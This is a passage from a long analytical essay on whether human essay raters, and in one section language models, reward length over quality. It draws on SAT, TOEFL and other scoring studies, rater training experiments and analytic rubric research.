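In the College Board's figures for live essays, each extra point on the 12-point scale went with about 30 more words, and essays with the same score had a standard deviation of about 64 words around their average length. If someone drew equal numbers of essays from each of the six levels, and these patterns held across the whole scale, the correlation between length and score would rise from 0.62 to about 0.85. The lowest-scoring essays would average about 140 words and the highest-scoring about 435. Perelman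 found averages of about 100 and 400, so the gap between the top and bottom samples was almost exactly what one would expect from the live essays.

However, the samples had surprisingly few exceptions. In this calculation the average lengths at neighboring levels are only 60 words apart, so many essays that deserve a 4 are longer than many that deserve a 5. Someone guessing from length alone would pick the right level a little less than half the time. For guesses to be right 90% of the time, the standard deviation within each level would have to be about 19 words instead of 64. Perelman's figure may be somewhat too high because he derived the pattern from some of the essays whose scores he was predicting, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

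A more likely explanation is that the panel chose clear-cut examples. Suppose its members differ in how much they care about length. They all give a 5 to a long, well-argued essay. When they read an equally well-argued short essay, one gives it a 5, another a 4 and a third a 3. The panel wants samples that nobody disputes, so it keeps the long essay and drops the short one. It may also drop a long, rambling essay that some members find thorough and others find empty. Enough of these choices would leave a set in which length and quality almost always go together, even if no one on the panel intended it.

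This is an inference, and testing it would require the word counts of the essays that the panel considered and rejected. Agreed scores also contain less random error than the scores of two hurried raters, which would strengthen the correlation with length even if the panel had chosen its samples at random. That could account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

Raters who learn from such a set can't tell whether an essay got a 6 for its argument or its length, because the 6s have both. Under the rubric, they should look for development and clear reasoning, but they can judge length much more quickly. Raters who rely on length might still pass certification. If length predicted 90% of the scores in the 50-response test described by Baldwin and colleagues, a rater who only estimated word counts would get about 45 right and could pass easily. If the test essays varied in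 length as much as live ones do, the same rater would get about 23 right and fail.

There is no direct evidence that the SAT's anchor papers taught raters to reward length. The correlation between length and score in live scoring was 0.62, far too low for raters to have gone by length alone. That figure is also typical of essay tests, so the SAT's raters do not seem to have favored length more than others did. But other programs probably chose their anchors in much the same way, so this comparison can't show how raters trained on a different kind of set would behave.

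During training, the raters may have studied good short essays that Perelman never saw. College Board officials said only that they had failed to release such essays to the public, and Winerip gives no separate result for the 16 anchor papers.

### Anchor papers of different lengths

To reduce length bias, McCaffrey and colleagues recommend including both short and long anchor papers at every score level. Length would then no longer distinguish a 4 from a 6, so raters would have to look for other differences.

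The idea is older than their guide. Fleckenstein and colleagues mention that training raters on responses of varied length at each score level might reduce any tendency to reward longer texts. They credit the suggestion to Bejar's *A Validity-Based Approach to Quality Control and Assurance of Automated Scoring* (2011).

The recommendation is reasonable, but fifteen years later there still seems to be no published experiment that tests it. Fleckenstein and colleagues don't cite one. The two studies they use instead compare experienced raters with new ones, which can't show what a different set of anchors would do. McCaffrey and colleagues advise programs to document how they chose their anchors and whether these covered a range of responses, but they don't report any measurements of how that variety affects scores.

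Excellent short essays to use as anchors could also be hard to find. CJR's *Obfuscate Your Way to The Top* (2005) puts the number of SAT test-takers at about 2.5 million a year, so even if only one essay in a thousand were both short and excellent, there would be 2,500 of them annually. But programs may need anchors before a question goes into general use. The College Board tried out each SAT question on a sample of at least 300 responses, which might not include any such essays.

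The number of anchors is another constraint. Sixteen papers over six levels leaves two or three per level. Including both a short and a long paper at each level would fill most of those places, leaving little room to show different kinds of argument or evidence. Programs could use more anchors, but raters would need longer to study them and might remember them less well.

The most useful anchors may also be the ones that panels find hardest to agree on. To score a brilliant essay of 220 words, a panel has to decide how much development a top score requires. If the panel drops the essay to avoid disagreement, raters will have to decide that on their own whenever they meet a similar one. It would be better for the panel to settle the question during selection and explain its reasons in the notes that accompany the anchor.

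Even then, a biased panel could build its bias into a set of anchors that looks balanced. If its members undervalue short essays, a short essay will have to be better than a long one to earn a 6 from them. Raters would learn from these anchors that short essays can get top scores, but only by meeting a higher standard. Varying the length of the anchors removes the simplest version of the cue but can't correct the panel's own scores.

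The College Board's proposed experiment suggests a way to avoid this problem. A program could write pairs of essays with the same argument and examples, one concise and one wordy, and use them in training alongside real responses. The panel would still have to decide whether the wordier version deserved the same score or a lower one, but it could do so openly, with both versions to compare.

One could also argue for leaving the anchors as they are. If better writers do write more, a hurried rater can use length as a clue to quality, and a rater who stopped using it might make more mistakes on average. Baldwin and colleagues advise programs to train raters on responses representative of those they will score, and in a representative set most of the best essays would be fairly long. But a student who makes a strong case in few words loses out when raters use length as a shortcut, even if the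 shortcut works well for everyone else. A program could keep its practice responses representative and still choose anchors that show that length alone does not decide the score.

A fairly simple experiment could test the effect of the anchors. Researchers would randomly assign raters to two groups and give both the same rubric and the same amount of training. One group would study anchors in which length rises with score, and the other would study short and long anchors at every score level. Both groups would then score the same live essays, and the researchers would compare how many points each group's scores rose, on average, per extra 100 words.

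Both groups would be scoring the same essays, so better writers' tendency to write more could not explain a difference between them. If the figure was 1.3 points in the first group and 0.8 in the second, the anchors would explain the difference, apart from chance. If it was 1.3 in both, raters' preference for length would probably have another source, or length would be a fair sign of quality.

The lower figure would not necessarily be more accurate, because raters might have become so wary of length that they undervalued essays that needed the space. To check, the researchers could add some of the matched pairs that Kobrin and colleagues proposed, or compare the scores with untimed writing by the same students.

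## Do trained raters reward length less? Evidence from TOEFL essays and scoring centers

Trained raters might reward length less than untrained people, because they have practiced applying a rubric that requires reasons and examples. Or they might reward it more, if the agreed scores they learned to match already favor long essays. Fleckenstein and colleagues measured how well length predicted the scores of ETS's trained raters after accounting for the students' English, then had student teachers with no rater training score some of the same essays.

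### Length in the scores of ETS raters

The students were eleventh-graders at academic-track schools in Germany and Switzerland. They had 30 minutes to answer a TOEFL question on a computer about whether a teacher's ability to relate well to students matters more than excellent knowledge of the subject. Two ETS raters scored each of the 2,389 essays from 0 to 5. The essays averaged 311 words and a score of 3.35.

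The researchers combined four measures of each student's English: school grade, reading comprehension, listening comprehension and the student's own opinion of their writing. This combined measure correlated with essay length at only 0.36. Together with background variables such as gender and general cognitive ability, it accounted for 38% of the variation in scores. Adding length raised the figure to 62%.

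The effect is easier to picture in points. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.72 and length one of 82 words, and the standardized weight on length, with proficiency held constant, was 0.41:

0.41 × 0.72 ÷ 82 ≈ 0.0036 points per word

After adjustment for English proficiency, an extra 100 words was therefore associated with about 0.36 more points on the six-level scale. Without the adjustment, the figure is about 0.52, so differences in proficiency explained roughly three-tenths of the apparent reward for length.

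The rest could still be fair, because none of the four measures tests whether a student can build an argument. In the earlier equation, *b*, the weight raters give to length for its own sake, could be zero. Length and score correlated at about 0.6. Given how closely the two raters agreed, their average score could correlate with true quality at about 0.9 at most. If raters ignored length, quality and length would have to correlate at about 0.7. That is high, but not absurd for a timed essay in a foreign language, especially as students were told to use as much of the 30 minutes as they could.

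Fleckenstein and colleagues thought the result could point to bias, and they ran an experiment to test it.

### The student teachers' scores

They recruited 84 student teachers at a university in northern Germany and gave them the TOEFL rubric. They took essays from the first study that both ETS raters had given the same score, sorted them by score (2, 3 or 4) and length (up to 261 words, 262–318, or 319 and over), and picked five for each of the nine combinations. Each student teacher had 15 minutes to look through nine essays, one from each combination, and then scored them.

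In this set, length and ETS score were unrelated by design. The student teachers gave long essays lower scores on average than short ones. If they had agreed with ETS, the two averages would have been the same, and if they had rewarded length more than ETS did, the long essays would have averaged higher.

| ETS score | Short essays | Medium essays | Long essays | Short minus long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
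| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 | 0.19 |
| All | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 | 0.41 |

Their averages rose from 1.81 for essays with an ETS score of 2 to 3.77 for those with a 4, so they weren't scoring at random. But among essays with the same ETS score, they preferred the short ones.

### Why the result has two readings

It would be natural to conclude that student teachers are biased against long essays, but the ETS raters may have rewarded length themselves.

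Suppose ETS raters add 0.2 points to a long essay for its length, take 0.2 off a short one for its brevity, and give both a 4. The long essay then deserves 3.8 and the short one 4.2. A student teacher who judges quality perfectly and ignores length will score the short essay 0.4 points higher, almost exactly the average gap in the experiment. Anyone who assumed the two 4s were accurate would wrongly conclude that this student teacher penalizes length.

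More generally, let ETS raters award *e* points per 100 words regardless of quality, and let student teachers award *t*. If two essays have the same ETS score and the long one has *d* hundred more words, the short one must be better by *ed*. The student teachers respond to that difference in quality but add their own reward for length, so they score the short essay higher by

*ed* − *td* = (*e* − *t*)*d*

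The experiment measures only the difference between *e* and *t*. A gap of 0.41 in favor of short essays means ETS raters reward length more than the student teachers do. The gap could arise because ETS raters overvalue length and the student teachers ignore it, because ETS raters are fair and the student teachers penalize length, or because ETS raters overvalue length and the student teachers penalize it.

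Chance errors in the ETS scores should have pushed the result the other way. Only 22 of the 429 short essays in the pool had received a 4, compared with 218 of the 437 long ones. When a high score is that rare in a group, an unusually large share of the essays that receive it will have been scored too high by chance. Likewise, the 15 long essays with a 2 had probably been scored somewhat too low. If length is even partly a fair sign of quality, the long essays in the experiment should have been slightly better than short ones with the same score. Using only essays on which both raters agreed reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The difference between the two groups' treatment of length may therefore be larger than 0.41 points.

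The gap is also very uneven, at 0.84 points among essays with a score of 2 and 0.19 among the others. If ETS raters simply added points for length, short essays should have scored higher by about the same amount at every level. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that many teachers of English as a foreign language see writing mainly as avoiding mistakes, and a long, weak essay contains a lot of them. This explanation fits the uneven gap better than ETS bias alone. It also means the student teachers are a poor model of an unbiased rater.

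### The case for trusting the ETS raters

Fleckenstein and colleagues rejected the possibility that the student teachers were right. They found it implausible that beginners would be less biased than highly trained professionals, whose scores, even if flawed, are the best available measure of writing quality. They concluded that ETS raters' attention to length is at least partly a sensible shortcut and that teachers would judge essays better if they used it too, within limits.

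They also had more specific reasons. German teachers are used to essay exams of about 90 minutes, in which length is probably a weaker sign of ability than in a 30-minute test. Teachers also read emails and other kinds of writing that ought to be short. ETS raters had trained extensively on five-paragraph essays, and according to Fleckenstein and colleagues this training included "a keen appreciation of text length."

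If ETS taught its raters to value length, their preference is evidence of what ETS wanted, but not that ETS was right to want it. The argument from expertise has a similar weakness. Training programs judge expertise largely by agreement with expert scores, so a trainee who picks up the experts' bias will look more expert. Professionals may well be better at judging almost everything else about an essay and still give too much credit for length.

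But the student teachers' preference doesn't show that people without rater training generally undervalue length either. Fleckenstein and colleagues found only two earlier studies of how length affects teachers' overall grades, Osnes (1995) and Birkel and Birkel (2002). In both, teachers gave longer texts higher grades, so a preference for length can evidently develop without scoring-center training.

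### Experienced raters and new ones

Experienced and new raters can score the same ordinary essays, so comparing the two groups avoids the problem of matching essays on expert scores. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two such comparisons, Barkaoui's *Explaining ESL Essay Holistic Scores* (2010) and Attali's *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment* (2016). In both, length and score were slightly more strongly correlated among the experienced raters, the opposite of what we would expect if experience taught raters to give length less weight.

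Attali recruited 48 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. None had substantial grading experience. In training, which took 32 minutes on average, they scored 20 essays and saw the correct score after each one. Eighteen passed, and 14 of them then scored 100 more essays from a college-level test. Attali compared them with 16 professionals who had each scored thousands of essays for the same test over at least nine months.

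The new raters did surprisingly well. Their scores correlated with the professionals' average at a median of 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the professionals, whose scores were part of that average. The professionals' scores followed length more closely than the new raters' did, although Attali had thought that less qualified raters might use length as an easy substitute for judgment. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen professional's scores would follow length more closely than a randomly chosen new rater's about 72% of the time.

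This evidence is only suggestive. The article describes the difference as significant at the 1% level, but the statistic it reports corresponds to a probability of about 4%. The new raters' scores also contained more random error, which weakens every correlation. Given the article's estimates of that error, a correlation with length of 0.60 would fall to about 0.575, which might explain part of the slight difference.

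The professionals' closer attention to length didn't seem to help them judge ability much better. If they had learned to use length as a sign of real ability, their scores should have better predicted how the same students did elsewhere. Attali compared the scores with those on a second essay by each student and on a test of reading and verbal reasoning, and found no significant difference between the groups on either. Professionals had scored the second essay too, so any preference for length would have helped their predictions there. With 30 raters and 100 essays, though, the study could easily have missed a small advantage.

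Both groups had some training, so the comparison is better evidence about experience than about training. The new raters had also passed a test of agreement with the professionals, which would tend to screen out raters who weighed length very differently. The gap might have been wider without that test.

Experienced and new raters also differ in how they treat criteria other than length. In *Do ESL Essay Raters' Evaluation Criteria Change With Experience?*, Barkaoui (2010) had 31 experienced and 29 new raters score essays by learners of English and explain their scores. The experienced raters were more severe and gave more weight to correct language, while the new raters gave more weight to argument. The experienced raters also referred more often to criteria that weren't in the rating scale. Long practice may therefore make raters' habits more alike without making them follow the rating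 scale more closely.

### What training and experience do improve

Training mostly improves raters' consistency. *Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) studied eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters before and after training for an English placement exam at the University of California, Los Angeles. Before training, the inexperienced raters were less consistent and varied more in severity. Afterward, the two groups were similar. *Teachers as raters* (Skar and Jølle, 2017) summarizes Weigle's work as showing that training helped raters understand the criteria and made each of them more self-consistent, but that differences between raters remained.

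Much longer training may not remove those differences either. Skar and Jølle examined a panel of Norwegian teachers that had held seven workshops of two or three days in its first two years and two a year after that. In 2015, eight randomly chosen members with two to five years of service scored the same 50 texts. The reliability of a single rater's scores was 0.61, up from 0.46 for the panel in 2010, although the earlier figure came from different raters and a slightly different calculation. The eight still fell into about five distinguishable levels of severity. In interviews, one said that her scores for the anchor papers often differed from the official ones, sometimes by two points. The most severe of the eight thought students in general needed to write longer texts.

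Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, followed new essay raters during live scoring. The raters became more accurate with experience on average, though individuals varied. An extra training session with a mentor increased accuracy on calibration essays by about six percent, but the effect was smaller on the known-score essays mixed into live work. Choi and Wolfe attribute the difference to the fact that only raters who have passed calibration score those essays, leaving less room for improvement.

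Evidence on experience is mixed. *Rater expertise in a second language speaking assessment*, a thesis on raters of a speaking test, found that training improved agreement and accuracy but barely changed severity, and that further experience added little. The better raters went back to the sample responses more often and took longer to decide. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* found that, among the 1,329 raters in the American program, those who had worked on nine or more scoring projects were no more accurate than those who had worked on fewer than four. Average accuracy didn't change noticeably from day to day either. Those raters scored short answers, and many were already experienced, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with Choi and Wolfe's.

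The American program's accuracy figures also don't show whether errors favor long or short responses, so, like the certification test described earlier, they can't reveal a length bias. The article on that program cites Wolfe, Song and Jiao (2016), who found that shorter essays and those with a more varied vocabulary were easier to score accurately. Raters may also be most tempted to rely on a quick impression of length when an essay is long.

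### Removing the preference, or teaching it

None of this evidence shows that ordinary training removes a preference for length. ETS's raters were highly trained, yet length still strongly predicted their scores after the adjustment for proficiency, though longer essays surely deserved some of that advantage.

Training probably leaves most of the preference for length in place, and may strengthen it a little. Trainees learn mainly by comparing their scores with agreed ones. If the agreed scores reward length too much, a trainee who marks down a long, repetitive essay will see that the agreed score is higher, and one who admires a short essay will see that it is lower. After enough corrections, a sensible trainee will adjust, even if nobody mentions length. Anchor papers that vary in length would help only if their scores were right.

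The evidence that training teaches the preference for length is weaker. The comparisons of experienced and new raters found only slight differences, and they compared different people. Those who stay in scoring for years may have valued length from the start, or may have kept their jobs because they agreed with experts who did. To separate these explanations from an effect of training, researchers would have to follow the same raters over time. They could use Weigle's design, which collected scores from the same people before and after training, to check whether each rater's scores rose more steeply with length afterward.

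The Massachusetts raters who stopped favoring handwriting had been told about the bias and had seen it in their own scores. Practicing to match expert scores does not teach raters about length bias or show them that bias in their own scores.

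## Analytic rubrics: six separate scores for TOEFL essays

A rater who gives one overall score can reward length without saying what quality it indicates. Analytic scoring makes this harder because the rater must judge qualities such as grammar separately, and three pages of faulty sentences show no better grammar than one page. Length could still raise the score for development, where longer essays may deserve more, but it should have little effect on the other scores.

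ETS tested analytic scoring on essays from an earlier, computer-based version of the TOEFL. In *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008) took 930 essays that already had holistic scores and had raters score them again on six separate scales. Word count was almost as closely related to the development scores as to the holistic scores, and it was strongly related to most of the other analytic scores.

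### One short essay under both rubrics

One of the essays was a 119-word response by a Japanese speaker on whether history and literature are more important to study than science and mathematics. Its analytic scores are more informative than its holistic score, which was 3 out of 6. A 3 on that scale can mean poor organization, too few details, badly chosen words or an accumulation of errors, and the student would not know which.

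| Scale | This essay | Average essay | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 3.0 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Organization | 3.5 | 3.8 | 6 |
| Vocabulary | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Sentence variety | 1.5 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Grammar | 1.5 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Mechanics | 5.0 | 3.1 | 5 |

The student needed to work on sentences and grammar but had nothing to fix in mechanics, which covers spelling and punctuation. Lee and colleagues found profiles this uneven in about one essay in eight, while most essays scored about the same on every trait.

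Good mechanics did little to raise the holistic scores of short essays. In the groups of uneven essays where mechanics was the strongest quality, essays averaged 131 words for one question and 153 for the other, and their average holistic scores were 2.8 and 3.1. In the groups where mechanics was clearly the weakest quality, essays averaged 371 and 345 words, and their average scores were 5.2 and 5.1.

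### Word count and the six scores

Half the essays answered the question about history and science, and the other half discussed the advantages and disadvantages of young children spending a lot of time on sports. Two raters scored each essay on each scale, and Lee and colleagues correlated the average of the two scores with word count.

| Score | History question | Sports question |
|---|---|---|
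| Holistic | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Development | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Vocabulary | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Organization | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sentence variety | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Grammar | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mechanics | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Even the mechanics score correlated with essay length about as strongly as the SAT's overall essay score did. But two features of the study made all these correlations higher than they would be in ordinary scoring.

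One was the choice of essays. For each question, the researchers combined 200 random essays with 265 chosen to cover the full range of scores, including 50 at each level from 2 to 6. As with the SAT's sample essays, adding more essays with high and low scores strengthens the correlation with length. The holistic scores in this set had a standard deviation of 1.4. If the standard deviation for ordinary test-takers was 1.0, the correlation of 0.89 would fall to about 0.81, which is still very high.

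The other was a rule that raters give any essay of fewer than about 90 words a fixed low score on every scale, because it contained too little to judge. On the printed rubrics this score was a 1 for the four language scales and a 2 for development and organization. A student who wrote 80 faultless words therefore got the lowest possible score for mechanics. If essay lengths were roughly normally distributed, the rule affected about one essay in eight.

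Neither feature explains why development scores followed length much more closely than mechanics scores did, so that difference is probably real. All the scores came from the same essays, and the short-essay rule applied to every scale.

Most programs need a single result, so they would combine the six scores. The correlations among the scales imply that an equally weighted combination would correlate with word count at 0.86 for the history question and 0.87 for the sports question, almost as strongly as the holistic scores do. Combining the scales averages out much of their random error but keeps what they have in common, including their relationship with length.

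A program could weaken the relationship by giving mechanics more weight, but few people would want an essay test that mainly measured spelling. Existing rubrics tend to give mechanics little weight. Lee and colleagues describe a well-known one from 1981 that gives content 30 points out of 100 and mechanics only 5.

### Comparing essays of the same length

The six scores also correlated highly with each other, and Lee and colleagues wanted to know how much of this was due to length. They used partial correlation, which roughly asks whether, among essays of the same length, those that score well on one scale also score well on another. It works by predicting each score from word count, subtracting the prediction, and correlating what is left. For scores *x* and *y* and length *L*, the simplest version is

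(*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xL</sub>*r*<sub>yL</sub>) ÷ √[(1 − *r*<sub>xL</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>yL</sub>²)]

For development and organization on the history question, this gives

(0.84 − 0.88 × 0.80) ÷ √[(1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.80²)] ≈ 0.48

The researchers also allowed for a curved relationship with length, which lowered the figure to 0.39. Other pairs fell sharply too.

| Pair of scores | History: before | History: after | Sports: before | Sports: after |
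|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Organization and grammar | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Sentence variety and grammar | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Holistic and development | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Holistic and vocabulary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that the high correlations among the scores were largely due to length. Among essays of the same length, vocabulary, sentence variety and grammar were all more closely related to the holistic score than development was. An essay's development score adds fairly little information about its holistic score beyond what its length already provides.

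This does not show that the raters were biased, because subtracting the effect of length also subtracts some of the real ability that goes with writing more.

Random error also makes the drop look larger than it is. Length accounts for about 77% of the variation in development scores on the history question. Judging by how often the two raters differed, about half of the remainder is rater error. The same is true of organization. Two sets of scores that are half error can't correlate very highly, even if the raters are judging the same thing. Correcting for this error brings the correlation back up from 0.48 to roughly 0.9 or more. So raters may have barely distinguished development from organization, even among essays of the same length.

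### When one score influences the next

The overlap may also come from the halo effect, in which a rater who admires an essay's ideas also scores its grammar generously. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) distinguishes this illusory halo from true halo, where the qualities themselves overlap. For example, a student with a large vocabulary probably finds it easier to develop an idea.

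For 800 of the 930 TOEFL essays, one group of raters scored development and organization, and a different group scored the four language scales. Development and vocabulary scores still correlated at 0.85 and 0.82 on the two questions, so a halo effect within a single rater's scores can't explain most of the overlap.

The language scores showed signs of a halo effect. When two raters disagreed about an essay's sentence variety, the one who scored it higher also tended to score its grammar higher (the study estimated that these differences correlated at about 0.4). Development and organization showed almost no such pattern, so individual raters' impressions probably don't explain why those two scores were so similar. Either the two qualities overlap or the raters all responded to the same cue, possibly length.

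*Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012), a study by the testing company Pearson, measured the halo more directly. Six groups of 40 raters scored 2,000 essays by seventh-graders. Four groups scored one quality each: development, organization, voice or conventions. The fifth scored all four, and the sixth gave holistic scores. The average correlation between qualities was 0.54 when different raters scored them and 0.67 when the same raters scored them all. That difference is a reasonable estimate of the halo, although the researchers did not assign raters to groups at random.

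Even when different people scored organization and voice, however, Lai and colleagues estimated that the two traits correlated at 0.99 after correcting for rater error. They concluded that raters could distinguish at most two things, conventions and general writing ability, and those still correlated at 0.85.

Lai and colleagues also found that scores from the single-quality groups had more in common than the four qualities seemed to explain, which they called "somewhat odd". All the raters may have been responding to length, since even a rater who scores only organization can see how long an essay is. Lai and colleagues did not test this, but they recommended studying whether other aspects of an essay influence people who score a single quality.

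Other surface features can also affect more than one scale. In the Massachusetts handwriting experiment, typing lowered scores for both topic development and conventions.

Analytic scoring doesn't necessarily make raters agree more, either. In the Pearson study, raters who scored all four qualities agreed less on each one than raters who scored only that quality. In Çetin's *Reliability of Raters for Writing Assessment* (2011), 31 mostly inexperienced teachers in Istanbul scored student essays. Pairs who gave an overall score without a written rubric agreed more closely than pairs who used an eight-part analytic rubric. But the pairs scored different essays, and raters who rely on overall impressions may agree because they like the same surface features.

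The order of the scales may matter too. In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, Kim had 11 newly trained Korean raters score 30 essays three times, at least a week apart. The raters saw one criterion at a time on a computer and could not go back. The average correlation between criteria was 0.76 when the order was content, organization, vocabulary and language use, 0.79 in the reverse order, and 0.74 in random order. Kim suggests that shuffling helps because it separates similar criteria, such as content and organization, but the improvement was small.

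A larger difference appeared between these raters and four experienced teachers who had scored the same essays earlier. The teachers scored one criterion per session, in sessions at least a week apart. Their correlations between criteria ranged from 0.23 to 0.61, compared with 0.60 to 0.90 for the new raters. Experience may explain much of the difference, but the long breaks may also have helped by letting the teachers forget their earlier scores. Reading every essay four times would be expensive for a large program.

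### The grid in Western Australia

Rubrics are usually grids with the same number of levels for every criterion. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, argue that this layout itself pushes raters toward uniform scores.

They were investigating why students' totals on Western Australia's school writing test clustered around 9, 18 and 27. Raters scored stories on nine criteria, so these are the totals for a 1, a 2 or a 3 on every criterion. About 55% of students got the same score on at least seven of the nine. The same students' reading and mathematics results had no such peaks.

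The researchers first suspected a halo effect, because raters made an overall judgment before scoring the separate criteria. They had nine raters score one criterion each, without seeing one another's scores, but the pattern remained. They then examined the wording of the rubric's level descriptions. A story with a beginning and a complication qualified for level 2 in form, and it almost by definition contained the related ideas that qualified it for level 2 in organization. Rewriting such descriptions reduced the uniformity only modestly.

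The testing program finally abandoned the grid. Its English team compared about 100 stories and gave each criterion as many levels as they could tell apart, such as seven for sentence structure and three for paragraphing. The peaks had appeared every year for five years, but they disappeared with the new rubric and did not return in the next three years. Australia later based its national writing rubric on the new design.

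Humphry and Heldsinger explain that when a criterion has too many levels, raters can't tell them apart and fall back on their overall impression. When it has too few, raters can't record differences they see.

The new rubric probably did help raters distinguish the criteria, but the peaks could have disappeared even if some of the halo survived. A rater who found a story average in every way would have given it nine 2s on the old rubric, for a total of 18. On the new rubric, the same impression might produce a 2 for paragraphing and a 4 for sentence structure, and such scores don't add up to the same few totals.

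In a separate study, the same researchers had 20 people choose the better story from each pair they were shown. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.92 with scores from the new rubric. This is good evidence that the totals reflected what people thought of the stories overall. But it doesn't rule out a length bias, because people who compare whole stories may also favor longer ones.

### Language models as raters

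Language models can also score essays under either kind of rubric. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on almost 40,000 essays from three public collections. One collection had holistic scores from human raters, and the other two had analytic scores, one on six scales and the other on three. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B performed best.

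The researchers measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalizes large disagreements most. With the full rubric in its instructions, Llama reached 0.60 on the holistic essays. On the analytic essays, it did better when the instructions only named the scales, but even then its average agreement was just 0.32 on the six-scale collection and 0.41 on the three-scale one. It was also much harsher than human raters about some kinds of errors. In the six-scale collection, it scored grammar and conventions about a point lower than they did on a five-point scale.

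The correlations between score and length were as follows.

| Essays | Scoring | Human raters | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| American school students | Holistic | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| English learners | Six scales | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Students of English as a foreign language | Three scales | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Kucia and colleagues take the first row as a sign that the model judged content more strictly and avoided the human tendency to confuse length with quality. A simpler explanation is that the model may have given length as much weight as the human raters did and been less consistent. The agreement figures imply that its holistic scores correlated with the human ones at about 0.6. If the model had merely reproduced the human scores with a lot of random error added, its correlation with length would have been about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43. The actual correlation was slightly higher, at 0.47.

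Random error can't explain the second row, because it would have pushed the model's correlation below the human figure of 0.18. The model's correlation was 0.33, so its scores seem to have tracked length more closely than the human raters' scores did, even though it was scoring separate qualities.

The TOEFL study is a better test than the table of whether human raters pay less attention to length when they use analytic rubrics, because the same essays received both kinds of scores. The difference was small. The table seems to show that they do, but each row comes from different students doing different tasks. Kucia and colleagues did not test proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude, which may treat length differently.

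### Scales that reward amounts and scales that reward rates

The TOEFL rubrics help explain why scores on some scales correlated more strongly with essay length than others. Raters scored grammar and mechanics by the share of sentences that contained errors. An essay got a 5 if no more than a quarter of its sentences had errors, and a 4 if the share was between 26% and 50%. An essay twice as long with the same share of sentences containing errors would get the same score, provided both essays were long enough that the short-essay rule didn't apply.

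The development score depended on how many main points the writer developed and how fully. A 4 required some explanation or example for at least half of the main points. A 6 required at least two points developed in depth, for example by giving a reason, explaining it, illustrating it and drawing a conclusion. Each step takes more words, so the score partly measures length, though a rater who applies the rubric properly should reward only words that add a step.

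But a score of 6 did not require a very long essay. Two points with four steps each could fit into eight sentences, or about 160 words at 20 words per sentence. The average essay in the study had about 210 words. The wording of the rubric alone therefore can't explain a correlation of 0.88. Students who can develop an argument probably also write more, and raters may have given credit for length itself.

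Some rubrics include length as a criterion. In Kim's experiment, the highest level of the content scale calls for "a substantial number of words" for the time available, and the lowest level mentions "very few words", so a rater who rewards length on that scale is following instructions. Chatbot developers could build in the same preference for length by having annotators score an attribute such as completeness.

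Vocabulary and sentence variety fall somewhere in between. Raters gave higher scores for a wider range of words and structures, and a short essay has less room to show that range. Organization is similar, because an essay needs several ideas before a rater can judge how well they fit together.

The evidence that raters were scoring more than length is strongest for mechanics. ETS's essay-scoring software, e-rater, counted mechanical errors per word, and its measure of accuracy correlated with the raters' mechanics scores at 0.59. The correlation was still 0.43 after Lee and colleagues controlled for length, so the raters were evidently responding to the errors themselves. The evidence is weaker for grammar, where the correlation was only 0.37, and 0.17 after controlling for length. This may be partly because the software detected few differences in grammar between essays.

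Other surface features can still affect a separate mechanics score. Misspellings are easier to miss in handwriting, so a student's mechanics score could depend on whether the essay was typed.

To reward development without rewarding length, a program could have raters judge how well an essay supports its best point instead of how many points it supports. The rubric would still need anchor papers that show a short essay supporting its best point well, because raters might otherwise go back to counting points.

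## Two raters and an adjudicator: Advanced Placement, SAT and TOEFL scoring

An essay's score can depend heavily on who reads it. *A Comparison of Rater Calibration Methods* (Denny, 1990) describes an ETS study in which 53 people from several fields scored 300 essays by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. Every essay received at least five different scores, and about a third received all nine. A second rater and an adjudicator protect students from one rater's lapses, but they do little to correct a preference for long essays when both raters share it.

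### Two scores and the gap between them

On the 2005 SAT, the College Board added the two raters' scores if they were equal or one point apart, so a 4 and a 5 made 9 out of 12. Kobrin and colleagues explain that if the gap was larger, an expert rater scored the essay and the College Board doubled that score. For example, if the raters gave a 3 and a 5 and the expert gave a 4, the essay received an 8. The expert's score replaced the first two, so one person decided the scores of the essays that raters disagreed about most.

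Some schools still give an SAT essay. According to the College Board's *SAT with Essay Understanding Scores* (2025), two people each score the essay from 1 to 4 on reading, on analysis and on writing. Adding their points gives three separate scores from 2 to 8.

Fleckenstein and colleagues report that, for the TOEFL essays in the German and Swiss study, ETS averaged the two raters' scores if they were one point apart, so a 3 and a 4 became 3.5. If the scores differed by two or more points, a third rater scored the essay. Denny describes another common rule, in which the program drops whichever of the three scores is furthest from the others.

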